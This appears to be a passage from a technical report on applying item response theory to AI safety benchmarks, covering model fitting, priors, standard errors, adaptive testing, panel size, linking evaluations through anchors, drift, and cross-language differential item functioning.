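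Next comes the fitting. The analyst doesn't know a, b or θ, and each depends on the others. Marginal maximum likelihood, the standard method, gets around this by assuming that the panel's θ values follow a known distribution, usually a normal one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any trial values of a and b, the analyst can then work out how probable each model's row of responses is at every possible θ, and average over the distribution. Multiplying these averages together gives the likelihood:

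L(a, b) = Π ∫ P(row | θ, a, b) φ(θ) dθ

The product is over the models, and φ is the assumed distribution of θ. A computer adjusts a and b to maximize L.

Suppose, for example, that θ can only be −1 or 1, with equal probability, and a model passes two items with a = 1. If both items have b = 0, the chance of two passes is 0.53 at θ = 1 and 0.07 at θ = −1, which averages 0.30. If both have b = 1, the average is 0.13. The lower difficulty therefore fits these responses better. A real fit makes the same kind of comparison for thousands of items at once, using every model's row of responses.

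Finally, the analyst holds a and b fixed and estimates each model's θ. Both groups assumed in advance that θ follows a standard normal distribution, an assumption called a prior, and took the most probable θ given the responses. That value satisfies

Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − Pᵢ) = θ

where xᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and Pᵢ is the chance of passing item i at that θ. Without the prior, the right-hand side would be zero, and the model's passes, weighted by a, would exactly match the number the formula expects. The prior pulls the estimate towards zero.

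The prior has a strong effect on the estimate of θ when there are few items. A model that passes eight of ten items with a = 1 and b = 0 gets θ = 1.39 without the prior and 0.90 with it. If it passes all ten, the estimate is 1.63 with the prior and not finite without it. A model that passes 100 out of 100 such items gets 3.36 with the prior. The estimate for a perfect score therefore depends on the length of the test and the prior, and the responses show only that θ is high.

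### The zero point and the unit

The θ scale has no natural zero and, under the 2PL model, no natural unit. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) gives the general rule. For any number m and any positive number s, an analyst can replace θ with (θ − m)/s, b with (b − m)/s and a with s × a. This leaves the product a(θ − b) unchanged, so every predicted response stays the same.

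The data alone can't determine m and s. In most fits, the analyst fixes them by setting the reference panel's average θ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Suppose one team does this with a broad panel, and a second team does it with a safer and more uniform panel, whose θ values have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first team's scale. A model at 1.2 on the first scale is at (1.2 − 0.8)/0.5 = 0.8 on the second. A model at 1.2 on the second scale is at 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.4 on the first. Both teams could therefore publish "θ = 1.2" for models that differ in safety, even if they used the same items and made no errors.

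Even the formula can differ between papers. Takayama and Shimizu multiply a by 1.702, an old convention that makes the logistic curve resemble the cumulative normal curve, so their a = 1 corresponds to a = 1.702 here. They also fitted a separate scale to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and warn that θ values from different subjects are not directly comparable.

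### How precise an estimate is

The precision of θ depends on how much information the items carry about it. In the 2PL model, the Fisher information from one item is

I = a²P(1 − P)

and the standard error of θ is 1/√(ΣI), with the sum running over the items the model took. P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, so an item carries the most information, a²/4, about a model whose θ equals the item's b. If a model is nearly certain to pass, seeing it pass adds very little.

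Suppose a model takes 50 items with a = 1 and has the same chance of passing each one.

| Chance of passing each item | Information from 50 items | Standard error of θ | Items needed for an error of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5 | 0.28 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.65 | 263 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.42 | 1,263 |

To compare two models, the analyst combines their standard errors. If each is 0.28, chance alone could explain a gap of up to about 0.8 units, and if each is 0.65, a gap of up to 1.8. Safety benchmarks often consist of items that the safest models nearly always pass, so they measure those models least precisely.

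These standard errors treat a and b as known. The real errors are larger, because the analyst estimated a and b too.

### The safest models on a saturated benchmark

This matters for the safest models on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues written by people. Spagliardi and colleagues found θ values from 1.19 to 6.06 on this benchmark among models with safety scores above 0.95. They present the spread as extra resolution and give no standard errors, but we can estimate these roughly.

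One failure in 1,000 items is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an expected failure rate anywhere from 0.003% to 0.56%. If every item has a = 1 and failures are rare on all of them, that range covers more than five units of θ. For a model that fails 43 of the 1,000 items, the range is about 3.1% to 5.8%, or only 0.6 units.

The formula that Spagliardi and colleagues use would give a much smaller standard error for the safest model, because it adds 1 to the information to account for the prior. At θ = 6.06, the equation for θ requires the expected failures, weighted by a, to exceed the observed ones by 6.06. If a = 1 throughout, the model's expected number of failures is about seven, compared with the one observed. Each expected failure adds about 1 to the information, so the total including the prior is about 8 and the standard error is 0.35. If a = 0.5 throughout, the standard error is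 0.49.

But this precision comes largely from the prior. Without the prior, and with a = 1, θ would rise to about 8, where the formula gives one expected failure, and the standard error would be about 1. The prior also fits these models badly. In a standard normal distribution, only about one model in a billion would have a θ above 6, and this panel had 77 models.

The benchmark shows that the model with one failure is safer on these items than the model with 43. It gives only a rough idea of how far apart they are, and it cannot reliably order models with one, two or three failures. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, 19 models scored between 0.95 and 1.00, so it also gives only a rough idea of the gaps between them and cannot reliably order those with close scores. Harder items would help separate these models more than a different formula would.

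### Adaptive testing

Knowing how much information each item provides also lets an evaluator choose items for a particular model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from computerised exams to language models. The program starts with an initial estimate of θ and runs the model on the unused item that provides the most information at that value. It then updates θ and repeats the process until it has used a set number of items.

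For example, suppose the current estimate is θ = 0, with a standard normal prior and no responses yet. An item with a = 1 and b = 0 has information of 0.25. An item with a = 2 and b = 1 has 0.42, so the program chooses it, although a model at θ = 0 would have only a 12% chance of passing. If the model passes, the estimate rises to 1.0. If it fails, the estimate falls only to −0.17, because a failure was already likely.

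An adaptive test tends to give each model items that the model passes about half the time, so evaluators have to compare models by estimated ability (θ) rather than by failure rate.

Spagliardi and colleagues tested how few items they could use without changing the ranking of the models. They repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and ran the adaptive test on the ten. They calculated the rank correlation between θ on the short test and the safety score on the full benchmark. The table shows the number of items at which the adaptive test first reached a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen items.

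| Benchmark | Models | Items | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

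On the first four benchmarks, the adaptive test used 80% to 99.9% fewer items. But a correlation of 0.90 among ten models is a fairly loose standard. If every model in a ranking of ten swaps places with a neighbour, the correlation is still 0.94. Six items are also too few to measure any one model precisely. Even if each had a = 2 and P = 0.5, the standard error of θ would be 0.38 with the prior's information included. The test can rank ten models fairly well with so few items because most of the models are far apart in ability.

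Random selection of items did slightly better than adaptive selection on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test in seven categories, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, fewer than any other method needed. Adaptive selection was ahead on SafetyBench only when the test was very short, with about 0.71 against 0.46 at 19 items.

Poor calibration may explain the SafetyBench result. Ten of the 29 models were set aside, which left only 19 to calibrate 11,435 items. An adaptive test selects items with a high estimated a, and with 19 models many items will have a high estimate by chance. But WMDP had the same number of models, and adaptive testing still did slightly better there.

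Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much discrimination varies between items before using an adaptive test, because choosing among equally informative items gains little. They measure this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the discrimination parameter, *a*, by its mean. The rule works for AIR-Bench, where the ratio is 0.92. It works less well for SimpleSafetyTests, which benefited from adaptive testing despite having the lowest ratio, 0.46.

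### A calibration with 192 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a larger panel of models, ranging from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. They fitted each benchmark separately and chose the 2PL model, although the Rasch model did better on one of their criteria for seven of the eight benchmarks.

The two criteria disagree on HarmBench because they penalize extra parameters differently. The 2PL has about 296 more parameters than the Rasch model, one for each item, and improves the fit by about 1,200 points on the scale that both criteria use. The Akaike criterion deducts 2 points per parameter, or about 590 in total, so it favors the 2PL. The Bayesian criterion deducts the logarithm of the number of models, which is about 5.1 points per parameter or 1,510 in total, so it favors the Rasch model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the second result to the size of the penalty,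 and point out that the estimated discriminations vary too much to fit the Rasch model's assumption that they are equal. The result is still a warning that 170 or so models provide little data for estimating each item's discrimination.

Adding more parameters did not help much. A three-parameter model, which sets a minimum probability of passing, did better by the Akaike criterion only on HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues think a lenient judge may have created that minimum. The four-parameter model never did better. On several benchmarks it fitted worse than the three-parameter model, which it includes as a special case, so the fitting procedure had failed to find the best fit.

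Estimates of a can also grow without limit. Suppose four models have θ values of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only the upper two pass an item with b = 0. The likelihood of those responses is 0.26 if a = 1, 0.85 if a = 5 and almost 1 if a = 20. It keeps rising as a increases, so no finite estimate maximizes it. A clean split like this is more likely to occur by chance when the panel of models is small.

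To prevent this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a prior on each item's discrimination and another on its intercept, −ab. To test the priors, they split the panel in half at random and fitted each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other half.

| | Retained without priors | Retained with priors |
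|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The drop is regression to the mean, which also affects items that get into a suite because a model happened to fail them. Because information depends on a², if the true discriminations are 28% of the estimated ones, the analyst overstates the information at θ = b by a factor of about 13 and reports a standard error 3.6 times too small. At 68%, the standard error is about 1.5 times too small. Any short test made from the most discriminating items will look more precise than it is, unless the analyst checks it on models that were not in the calibration.

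### How well short tests recover the full score

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did make that check, calibrating on three quarters of the models and testing on the remaining quarter, over 20 random splits. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full benchmark score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The scores predicted from the adaptively chosen items had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full benchmark scores. Running ten items instead of the whole benchmark reduces the amount of testing by 97% to 99%.

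The advantage shrank as the tests got longer. With 25 items, it was 4% to 21%. With 50, random items predicted the full score as well as adaptively chosen ones, or better, on five of the eight benchmarks. This makes sense because the full score is an average over all the items, and a random sample represents that mix by design, whereas an adaptive test concentrates on the items most useful for estimating θ.

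They also built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of the three broad tendencies they found in the data. The test for strictness in refusing had a prediction error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. For truthfulness the errors were 0.041 and 0.048, and for context-dependent harm they were nearly equal, at 0.065 and 0.067. A fixed test is less efficient than an adaptive one, but every model takes the same items, so their raw scores are also comparable.

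On HarmBench, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear advantage for adaptive testing with ten items, while Spagliardi and colleagues found none. The two groups used different panels of models and different numbers of items, and the first measured errors in the score while the second measured only ranks. Spagliardi and colleagues suspect that their models varied too little for the choice of items to matter.

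These savings don't account for the responses needed for calibration. Running 192 models on 296 HarmBench items takes about 57,000 responses. A ten-item test then saves 286 responses per new model, so a team would have to test about 200 new models to save as many responses as calibration used, unless it wanted the panel's results anyway. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend the approach for benchmarks that evaluators will reuse many times, and advise running the full benchmark for a one-off evaluation. A team that generates a new suite for every evaluation would have to calibrate again each time.

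### When θ adds little to the raw score

If the items are a random sample, ranking models by θ or by raw score makes little difference. Spagliardi and colleagues tried both on the same random subsets. With six items from AIR-Bench, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.74 for θ and 0.73 for the raw score. With 38 items, both were 0.93. With 260 items from Anthropic Red Team, it was 0.91 for θ and 0.96 for the raw score. The comparison slightly favours raw scores, because the full-benchmark ranking was also based on raw scores.

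The reason is that, on a random sample of items, a model that passes more items usually also has a higher total when the items are weighted by *a*. The two measures can still rank models differently, and *Position*, a 2025 paper on theories of capability, warns that switching from one to the other changes what researchers mean by capability.

Hofmann and colleagues did find a benefit from θ itself. They fitted 2PL models to results from 102 language models and then tracked six others during training. Scoring by θ made one benchmark a better predictor of the models' ranks on another benchmark of the same capability. Choosing items adaptively made the scores fluctuate less between training checkpoints. Spagliardi and colleagues did not repeat the test of prediction between benchmarks, because safety benchmarks cover different harms and there is no clear reason why one should predict another.

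For most safety evaluations, item response theory is mainly useful for choosing informative items, showing where a test is imprecise, and comparing models that took different items of known difficulty. It is less useful for improving the ranking of models that all took the same random items.

### Item parameters belong to a panel

Spagliardi and colleagues advise against treating the values of a and b as intrinsic properties of the items, because they are specific to the models in the panel. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly write that future models will need their own calibration.

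The invariance that Hambleton and Jones describe does not remove this need, because the formula may not fit both old and new models. Suppose a role-play item and an item with a false claim of authority both have b = 0 in a panel of older models. If developers then train newer models to resist role-play, the role-play item might have b = −2 in a newer panel while the other item stays at 0. Changing the scale's zero point or unit cannot account for this difference, because equal difficulties would remain equal. The old values would give the wrong θ for a new model that took mostly role-play items.

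The panel also determines which items stay in the calibration. An item that all of today's models pass drops out, even though a future model might fail it. If nearly all the models in the panel pass an item, its estimated difficulty depends on the few that fail.

### Small panels

Human exams often have thousands of test takers, but safety benchmarks have thousands of items and a few dozen models. Adding items makes the estimate of a model's ability (θ) more precise but does little for the estimates of an item's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b). In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in θ shrinks with the square root of the number of items, while the errors in a and b shrink with the square root of the number of models. Halving the error in an item's difficulty therefore takes four times as many models.

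Summing the information formula over models instead of items gives a rough standard error for an item's difficulty, b. For an item with a = 1, and with every θ known exactly, the standard error is at least 0.37 with 29 models and 0.14 with 192. If each model has a 95% chance of passing, it is 0.85 with 29 models and 0.33 with 192. Errors of this size could easily reverse the estimated difficulty order of two items.

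A panel can also give less information than its size suggests. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes leaderboard entries as pseudo-replicated, meaning that they are not independent draws from a population of models, because many are versions of one another. In the panel of 192 models, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and two entries appeared to be the same model under different names. If 192 models fell into 24 families of eight, and the errors within each family had a correlation of 0.3, the panel would give about as much information as 62 unrelated models.

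Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied these problems in 18,000 simulated conditions. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks, generated artificial responses, and checked whether four fitting methods could recover the true values. Two were classical methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many random samples of plausible parameter values. The others were variational inference, a faster approximation, and a neural network method like the one Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied to 41,871 items in *Lost in Benchmarks?*.

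Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that remained feasible could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when the panel was small or its θ values were far from normally distributed. This concern applies directly to the results of Spagliardi and colleagues, who used variational inference on 29 to 82 models. There is also little reason to expect normally distributed θ values on Anthropic Red Team, where most of the panel scored close to perfect.

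A test's overall reliability may not reveal such a problem. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated θ that reflects real differences between test takers. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) compared fits with and without the normal assumption on 496 sets of test data. One measure of reliability typically changed by only 0.005, but the item parameters and individual scores changed more. To check whether the assumption matters, an analyst should therefore refit without it and compare the values of a, b and θ directly.

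### Getting more from each model

If new models are scarce, a team can try to learn more from each one. Takayama and Shimizu replace the 1 or 0 in the response matrix with a fraction where they can. Many language models assign a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question, and a probability of 0.9 on the right answer provides more information than a mark of "correct". The same 2PL formula then describes the expected fraction.

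Takayama and Shimizu simulated a panel of 100 models with right-or-wrong responses. Adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the errors in a and b slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong responses. But when they started with 100 models that had probabilities, adding some with right-or-wrong responses at first increased the errors, because the method gave the noisier responses equal weight. How much the probabilities help depends on how noisy they are, which Takayama and Shimizu had to assume.

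Most safety items ask for a free-form response, so evaluators have no answer option whose probability they can measure. Instead, they can use the closest equivalent, the share of safe responses over several attempts, which the method also accepts. If a model responds safely in four of five attempts, the team can enter four passes out of five instead of a single 1 or 0. This reduces the effect of luck, but five attempts by one model cannot replace results from five models, because the team learns nothing about how other models respond to the item.

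Probabilities and right-or-wrong responses also have to measure the same thing. Takayama and Shimizu combined the two kinds of response from two public leaderboards, with a total of 6,544 model entries. For the 22 models on both leaderboards, the right-or-wrong responses tended to give a higher θ. A model that puts 60% of its probability on the correct option usually scores 1 when it has to pick one answer, but 0.6 when it is scored on that probability.

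Even with this many models, some items remained hard to calibrate. Of the 14,042 items, 3,697 had an estimated discrimination of zero and therefore no defined difficulty. Difficulty estimates can also be misleading when the discrimination, a, is just above zero, because the computer estimates the intercept, −ab, and divides it by −a to get the difficulty, b. With an intercept of 0.5, b is −1 if a is 0.5 but −50 if a is 0.01, even though every model has about a 62% chance of passing the second item.

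Uncertainty in the item estimates also made the estimates of model ability less certain. For the 22 shared models, the typical standard error of θ was 0.175 when Takayama and Shimizu treated a and b as known, and 0.239 when they included the error in estimating a and b. Safety panels are far smaller, so standard errors that omit this source of error could be much too low.

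## Putting two evaluations on one scale

Two calibrations usually have different zeros, because each analyst sets zero at the average of a different panel of models. Linking converts the estimates from one calibration to the scale of the other. It is possible only if the two evaluations share some items, share some models, or draw their items from the same population.

### What the evaluations can share

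Anchor items are items that appear in both evaluations. Their text is the same in both, so if their difficulties all shift by the same amount from one evaluation to the other, the shift must come from the scales.

Running the same model on both suites also puts them on one scale. Suppose the two teams whose models failed 10% and 40% of their suites both run a third model, and it fails 20% of the first suite and 60% of the second. If all the items within each suite are equally difficult and have a = 1, the third model is 1.4 units above the first suite's items and 0.4 units below the second's. The second suite is therefore 1.8 units harder, which accounts for the gap between 10% and 40%, so the two teams' models are about equally safe. With 100 items in each suite, the 1.8-unit estimate has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.6 units. Running more shared models would reduce that margin.

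*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this design to link separately calibrated parts of a benchmark. Human test-takers can rarely all answer every item, but a language model can. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts whole capability benchmarks on one scale, using existing results from many models.

Both evaluations have to use exactly the same version of each shared model. Truong and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, and the versions' θ values ranged from −0.63 to 0.99. Two teams that both reported using "GPT-3.5" could therefore get the link wrong by as much as 1.6 units. Models with downloadable weights are safer, because a company cannot change or withdraw a copy that a team already has.

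If both suites are random samples from one unchanged item population, their average difficulties differ only by chance, and the teams can compare failure rates directly. For example, if item difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between the averages of two 100-item suites has a standard error of about 0.2 units. The same reasoning could apply to random samples of models. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* notes that exam scales need no linking if the groups of test takers and graders have the same distributions. But two teams' panels are rarely random samples from one population.

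A team with a generated suite can use any of the three designs. It can save items and rerun them, run the same models on both suites, or generate both suites from the same seed with the same software and models.

There are fewer ways to link two evaluations when an auditor writes new items in reaction to each model, because the models share neither items nor an item population. A team could treat each of the auditor's instructions as an item and link the evaluations through shared instructions or shared models. An instruction's difficulty would then depend on everything the auditor does to follow it, so the link would hold only for the same auditor with the same settings. The team could also save the auditor's messages and send them unchanged to every model. The messages would then be ordinary fixed items, but they would target the weaknesses of the model the auditor was testing when it wrote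 them.

### A worked example

Suppose two evaluations share three anchors, and an analyst has fitted a Rasch model to each evaluation separately:

| | Difficulty in the first calibration | Difficulty in the second calibration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Anchor 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The anchors have lower difficulties in the second calibration because its panel was safer on average. To convert to the first scale, the analyst adds 0.8 to every θ and every b from the second calibration. A model with θ = 0.4 in the second evaluation is therefore at 1.2 on the first scale. It is safer than a model with θ = 0.9 in the first evaluation, even though its original θ was lower.

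This method is called mean/mean linking because the constant is the difference between the anchors' two mean difficulties. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* (Fischer, Rohm and colleagues, 2021) compares it with three alternatives. Weighted mean/mean linking gives more weight to anchors with precise difficulty estimates. Fixed parameter calibration holds the anchors at their first difficulties while fitting the second data set. Concurrent calibration fits both data sets together, with a single difficulty for each anchor. In simulations with 25-item tests, concurrent calibration reached a solution only about half the time, while the other three methods performed about equally well.

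A common rule of thumb is that anchors should make up about 20% of the items. Fischer and colleagues recommend a larger share when items differ in discrimination, as they do on safety benchmarks. Their simulated tests had 500 or 3,000 test takers, far more than any panel of models. With 29 models in each panel, the constant from three anchors has a standard error of at least 0.30, even if the anchors are perfectly stable. Using twelve anchors would halve this standard error.

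### An anchor that has moved

Suppose a fourth anchor has a difficulty of 1.4 in the first calibration and −0.6 in the second, a shift of 2.0, while the others have shifted by 0.8. If the analyst keeps it, the constant becomes (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 2.0)/4 = 1.1, and the model at 0.4 moves to 1.5 instead of 1.2.

To check an anchor for drift, the analyst can use a test described by Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*:

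t = (b₁ − b₂ − c)/SE

Here b₁ and b₂ are the anchor's two difficulties, c is the linking constant, and SE is the standard error of the difference. With c = 0.8 from the other three anchors, the fourth anchor is off by 1.2. With 29 models in each panel, SE is at least 0.6 once we include the error in c, so t is at most about 2, which is weak evidence when the analyst has checked four anchors. With 192 models in each panel, t could be about 5, which would almost never happen by chance.

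Which anchors seem to have drifted depends on c. With c = 1.1, the fourth anchor is off by only 0.9 and the other three are each off by 0.3 in the other direction, so the stable anchors seem to have drifted too. *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research* found the same effect in real data and recommends handling items one at a time, starting with the largest shift. *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* (Born, Fink and colleagues, 2019) used a procedure that removes drifting anchors, links again and retests until no remaining anchor shows significant drift or fewer than two are left.

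The analyst could instead keep every anchor and use a method that outliers affect less, such as taking the median of the four shifts, which is 0.8. *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning* (Engels, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) compared five approaches in simulations where a minority of items drifted. The best estimated a separate drift for each item and shrank the small ones towards zero. Robust linking, which gives outlying anchors less weight, came next. Methods that assumed no drift did worst when the drifts did not cancel out.

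None of these methods can prove which anchors changed in difficulty. The responses would look the same if the fourth anchor had not changed and the other three had become 1.2 units harder. The right constant would then be 2.0, and the model at 0.4 would be placed at 2.4. An analyst who chooses 0.8 assumes that most anchors are stable, and Strobl and colleagues point out that real data cannot confirm this.

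The analyst should therefore drop an anchor only for a reason that does not depend on the test result, such as someone posting the item online, a tool in the scenario changing, or the judge receiving new instructions. Without such a reason, reporting both 1.2 and 1.5 is more honest. The item may also have become easier because developers made newer models safer in exactly that respect, in which case dropping it would hide part of a real improvement.

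### Changing the unit as well as the zero

Under the 2PL model, the unit can differ too, so linking needs two constants, A for the unit and B for the zero. Born and colleagues give the conversion as θ₁ = Aθ₂ + B, where the subscripts show the scale. The analyst converts each b in the same way and divides each a by A. The mean/sigma method sets A to the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on the first scale divided by that on the second, and chooses B so that the means match after conversion. Suppose the three anchors still have difficulties of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 in the first calibration, but −2.0, −0.6 and 0.8 in the second. They are twice as spread out in the second, so A = 0.5. The means are 0.2 and −0.6, so B = 0.2 − 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.5. A model at 0.4 on the second scale is therefore at 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 on the first.

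A drifting anchor causes a larger error here because it affects both constants. Applying the mean/sigma method to the four anchors from the Rasch example gives an A of 1.45 instead of 1 and a B of 1.37 instead of 0.8. The model at 0.4 moves to 1.95 instead of 1.2.

Items with very low discrimination can also distort an average of difficulties, because a tiny error in an item's a can change its estimated b by many units. Characteristic-curve methods avoid this by comparing chances of passing instead of difficulties. The Haebara method chooses A and B so that each anchor's curve, its chance of a pass at every θ, matches as closely as possible in the two calibrations. The Stocking-Lord method matches the sum of the anchors' curves.

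Born and colleagues compared these methods in simulations with 50, 100 or 300 test takers per round. Methods based on means and standard deviations sometimes gave extreme errors in A and B, and Stocking-Lord did slightly better than Haebara. But the choice of method often matters less than the quality of the calibration. In the simulations in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, the choice of method had a relatively small effect. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.81 for difficulty but only 0.55 for discrimination.

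### Differential item functioning

Drift is one form of differential item functioning (DIF), which means that two groups have different chances of passing an item even at the same θ. For example, if an item has b = 0 and a = 1 for older models, a newer model with θ = 1 should fail it 27% of the time. If newer models with θ = 1 fail it 50% of the time, the item is one unit harder for them. A difference in failure rates alone does not show DIF, because a safer group should fail less often anyway.

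Engels and colleagues list several causes of drift in human tests, including growing familiarity with the content and changes in how people take the test. Similar drift can occur in tests of language models when items leak into training data, when the judge or system prompt changes, or when newer models are trained to resist one type of attack, such as role-play.

Leakage makes newer models look safer than they are. If an item and a good response to it end up in the training data, later models may pass the item from memory, which lowers its difficulty only for them. An analyst who keeps the item as an anchor will add too large a constant, as with the fourth anchor above.

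The drift test cannot detect leakage that affects every anchor equally. If all four anchors had leaked and become 1.2 units easier for the newer models, each would shift by 2.0. The test would find no drift, and the model at 0.4 would move to 2.4 instead of 1.2. Shared models could reveal the error. A model whose training ended before the anchors were published cannot have memorised them, so running some of these older models on the second suite's new items should give a constant close to 0.8.

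Truong and colleagues note that test makers have to replace leaked questions from time to time and calibrate the replacements. A generated suite makes replacing them easy. It also provides another way to check for leakage, since a new model that does much better on old items than on fresh ones from the same seed was probably trained on the old ones.

### Is difficulty stable across languages?

Translated tests help check whether an item's difficulty is stable, because the same models can take every version of it. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran about 100 language models on two capability tests and calibrated the items separately in each language. One test had 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and the other had 400 multiple-choice questions in seven.

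On the mathematics problems, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50 for difficulty and only 0.10 for discrimination, which measures how well an item separates models. When Dhar and colleagues split the panel of models in half and fitted each half in the same language, the two sets of discriminations had an average correlation of 0.61, so a shortage of models does not explain the low correlation between languages. An item's discrimination seems to depend heavily on its wording in each language.

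Dhar and colleagues then tested for DIF. As anchors, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. They linked each language to English through these anchors and tested the remaining items. On the mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the tested items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, and the average shift was 1.14 units. On the multiple-choice questions, the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 units. The average shifts ignore direction, so estimation error inflates them, but with 100 models it would typically account for only a few tenths of a unit.

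These models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and neither test measured safety. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested safety in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They ran 315 harmful prompts 10 times in each of 10 languages on 61 model configurations, which produced about 1.9 million responses. The configurations came from 16 models with up to four sampling settings each, so they provide much less independent information than 61 different models would.

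Their model extends the 2PL:

P(safe) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)])

δ, γ and τ are all zero for English. In any other language, δ is the change in a given model's safety, γ is the overall effect of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of a given prompt in that language. The measure of DIF is therefore τ.

Zhang and colleagues had trouble finding anchors. The standard method of removing drifting items round by round left none, because a prompt had to be stable in every language to survive. They instead chose the 40 prompts whose item parameters differed least from English on average, and allowed even these to shift slightly. They tested this method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had shifted. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had in fact shifted:

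| Prompts that shifted | Shifts in both directions equally | All shifts in one direction | Anchors chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | about 25% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 40% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 50% |

When half the prompts shifted in one direction, the method did worse than choosing anchors at random. It selects prompts whose results are consistent with one another, so it cannot distinguish a stable group from one that has shifted together. In the real data, about 59% of the estimated shifts were towards greater difficulty and 41% were towards less, so the real case is probably between the two extremes. But those estimates depend on the chosen anchors, so they cannot show that the anchors were right.

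The results show that a single correction for each language is not enough. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's overall effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The direction of the overall effect also depended on the model. Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest failure rates in English, including all 16 versions of xAI's Grok.

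Bad translations caused some of the largest shifts. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". If a translation makes a request harmless, models will answer it, and a judge that expects a refusal may count the answer as unsafe. But measured translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme shifts and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

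The list of shifted prompts also depends on the reference language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with each of the other languages in turn, the models' order by θ stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. But any two lists of the 100 most shifted prompts shared only about 55. The models' ranking is therefore more reliable than any claim that a particular prompt has shifted.

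Difficulties still carried over well enough to be useful. When Zhang and colleagues left out one language at a time and predicted the responses in it, the predictions ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. When they left out a whole family of models instead, the predictions were right 83.4% of the time, less often than using each prompt's average failure rate in each language (86.3%).

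Some analysts avoid the search for anchors by assuming that no item's difficulty shifts. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) compared about 80 models' cultural knowledge in English and 13 other languages, and gave each question the same difficulty in every language. This does little harm to the models' average θ if the shifts in a group of questions cancel out, but if they mostly go one way, they look like a difference in knowledge.

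These translation studies show that an analyst should check every anchor, even when the items are supposed to be equivalent. They do not measure how much an unchanged English prompt would drift between generations of models, because translation changes the item itself.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

An evaluator could try to predict the difficulty of new items from their text instead of linking through anchors or shared models. Exam boards have a similar interest, but they usually measure the difficulty of new questions by adding them, unscored, to real exams, according to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025). Collecting the data can take months, and calibration may require several thousand test takers.

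Truong and colleagues built a predictor of question difficulty for language model benchmarks, using 217,268 questions from 22 datasets and responses from 172 models. An existing language model, Llama 3 8B, turned each question into a list of 4,096 numbers that represent its content, and a linear formula converted these numbers into a Rasch difficulty. They chose the formula's weights to make the 172 models' responses as probable as possible. They also added a short description of the dataset to each question so that one formula could work for all 22 datasets.

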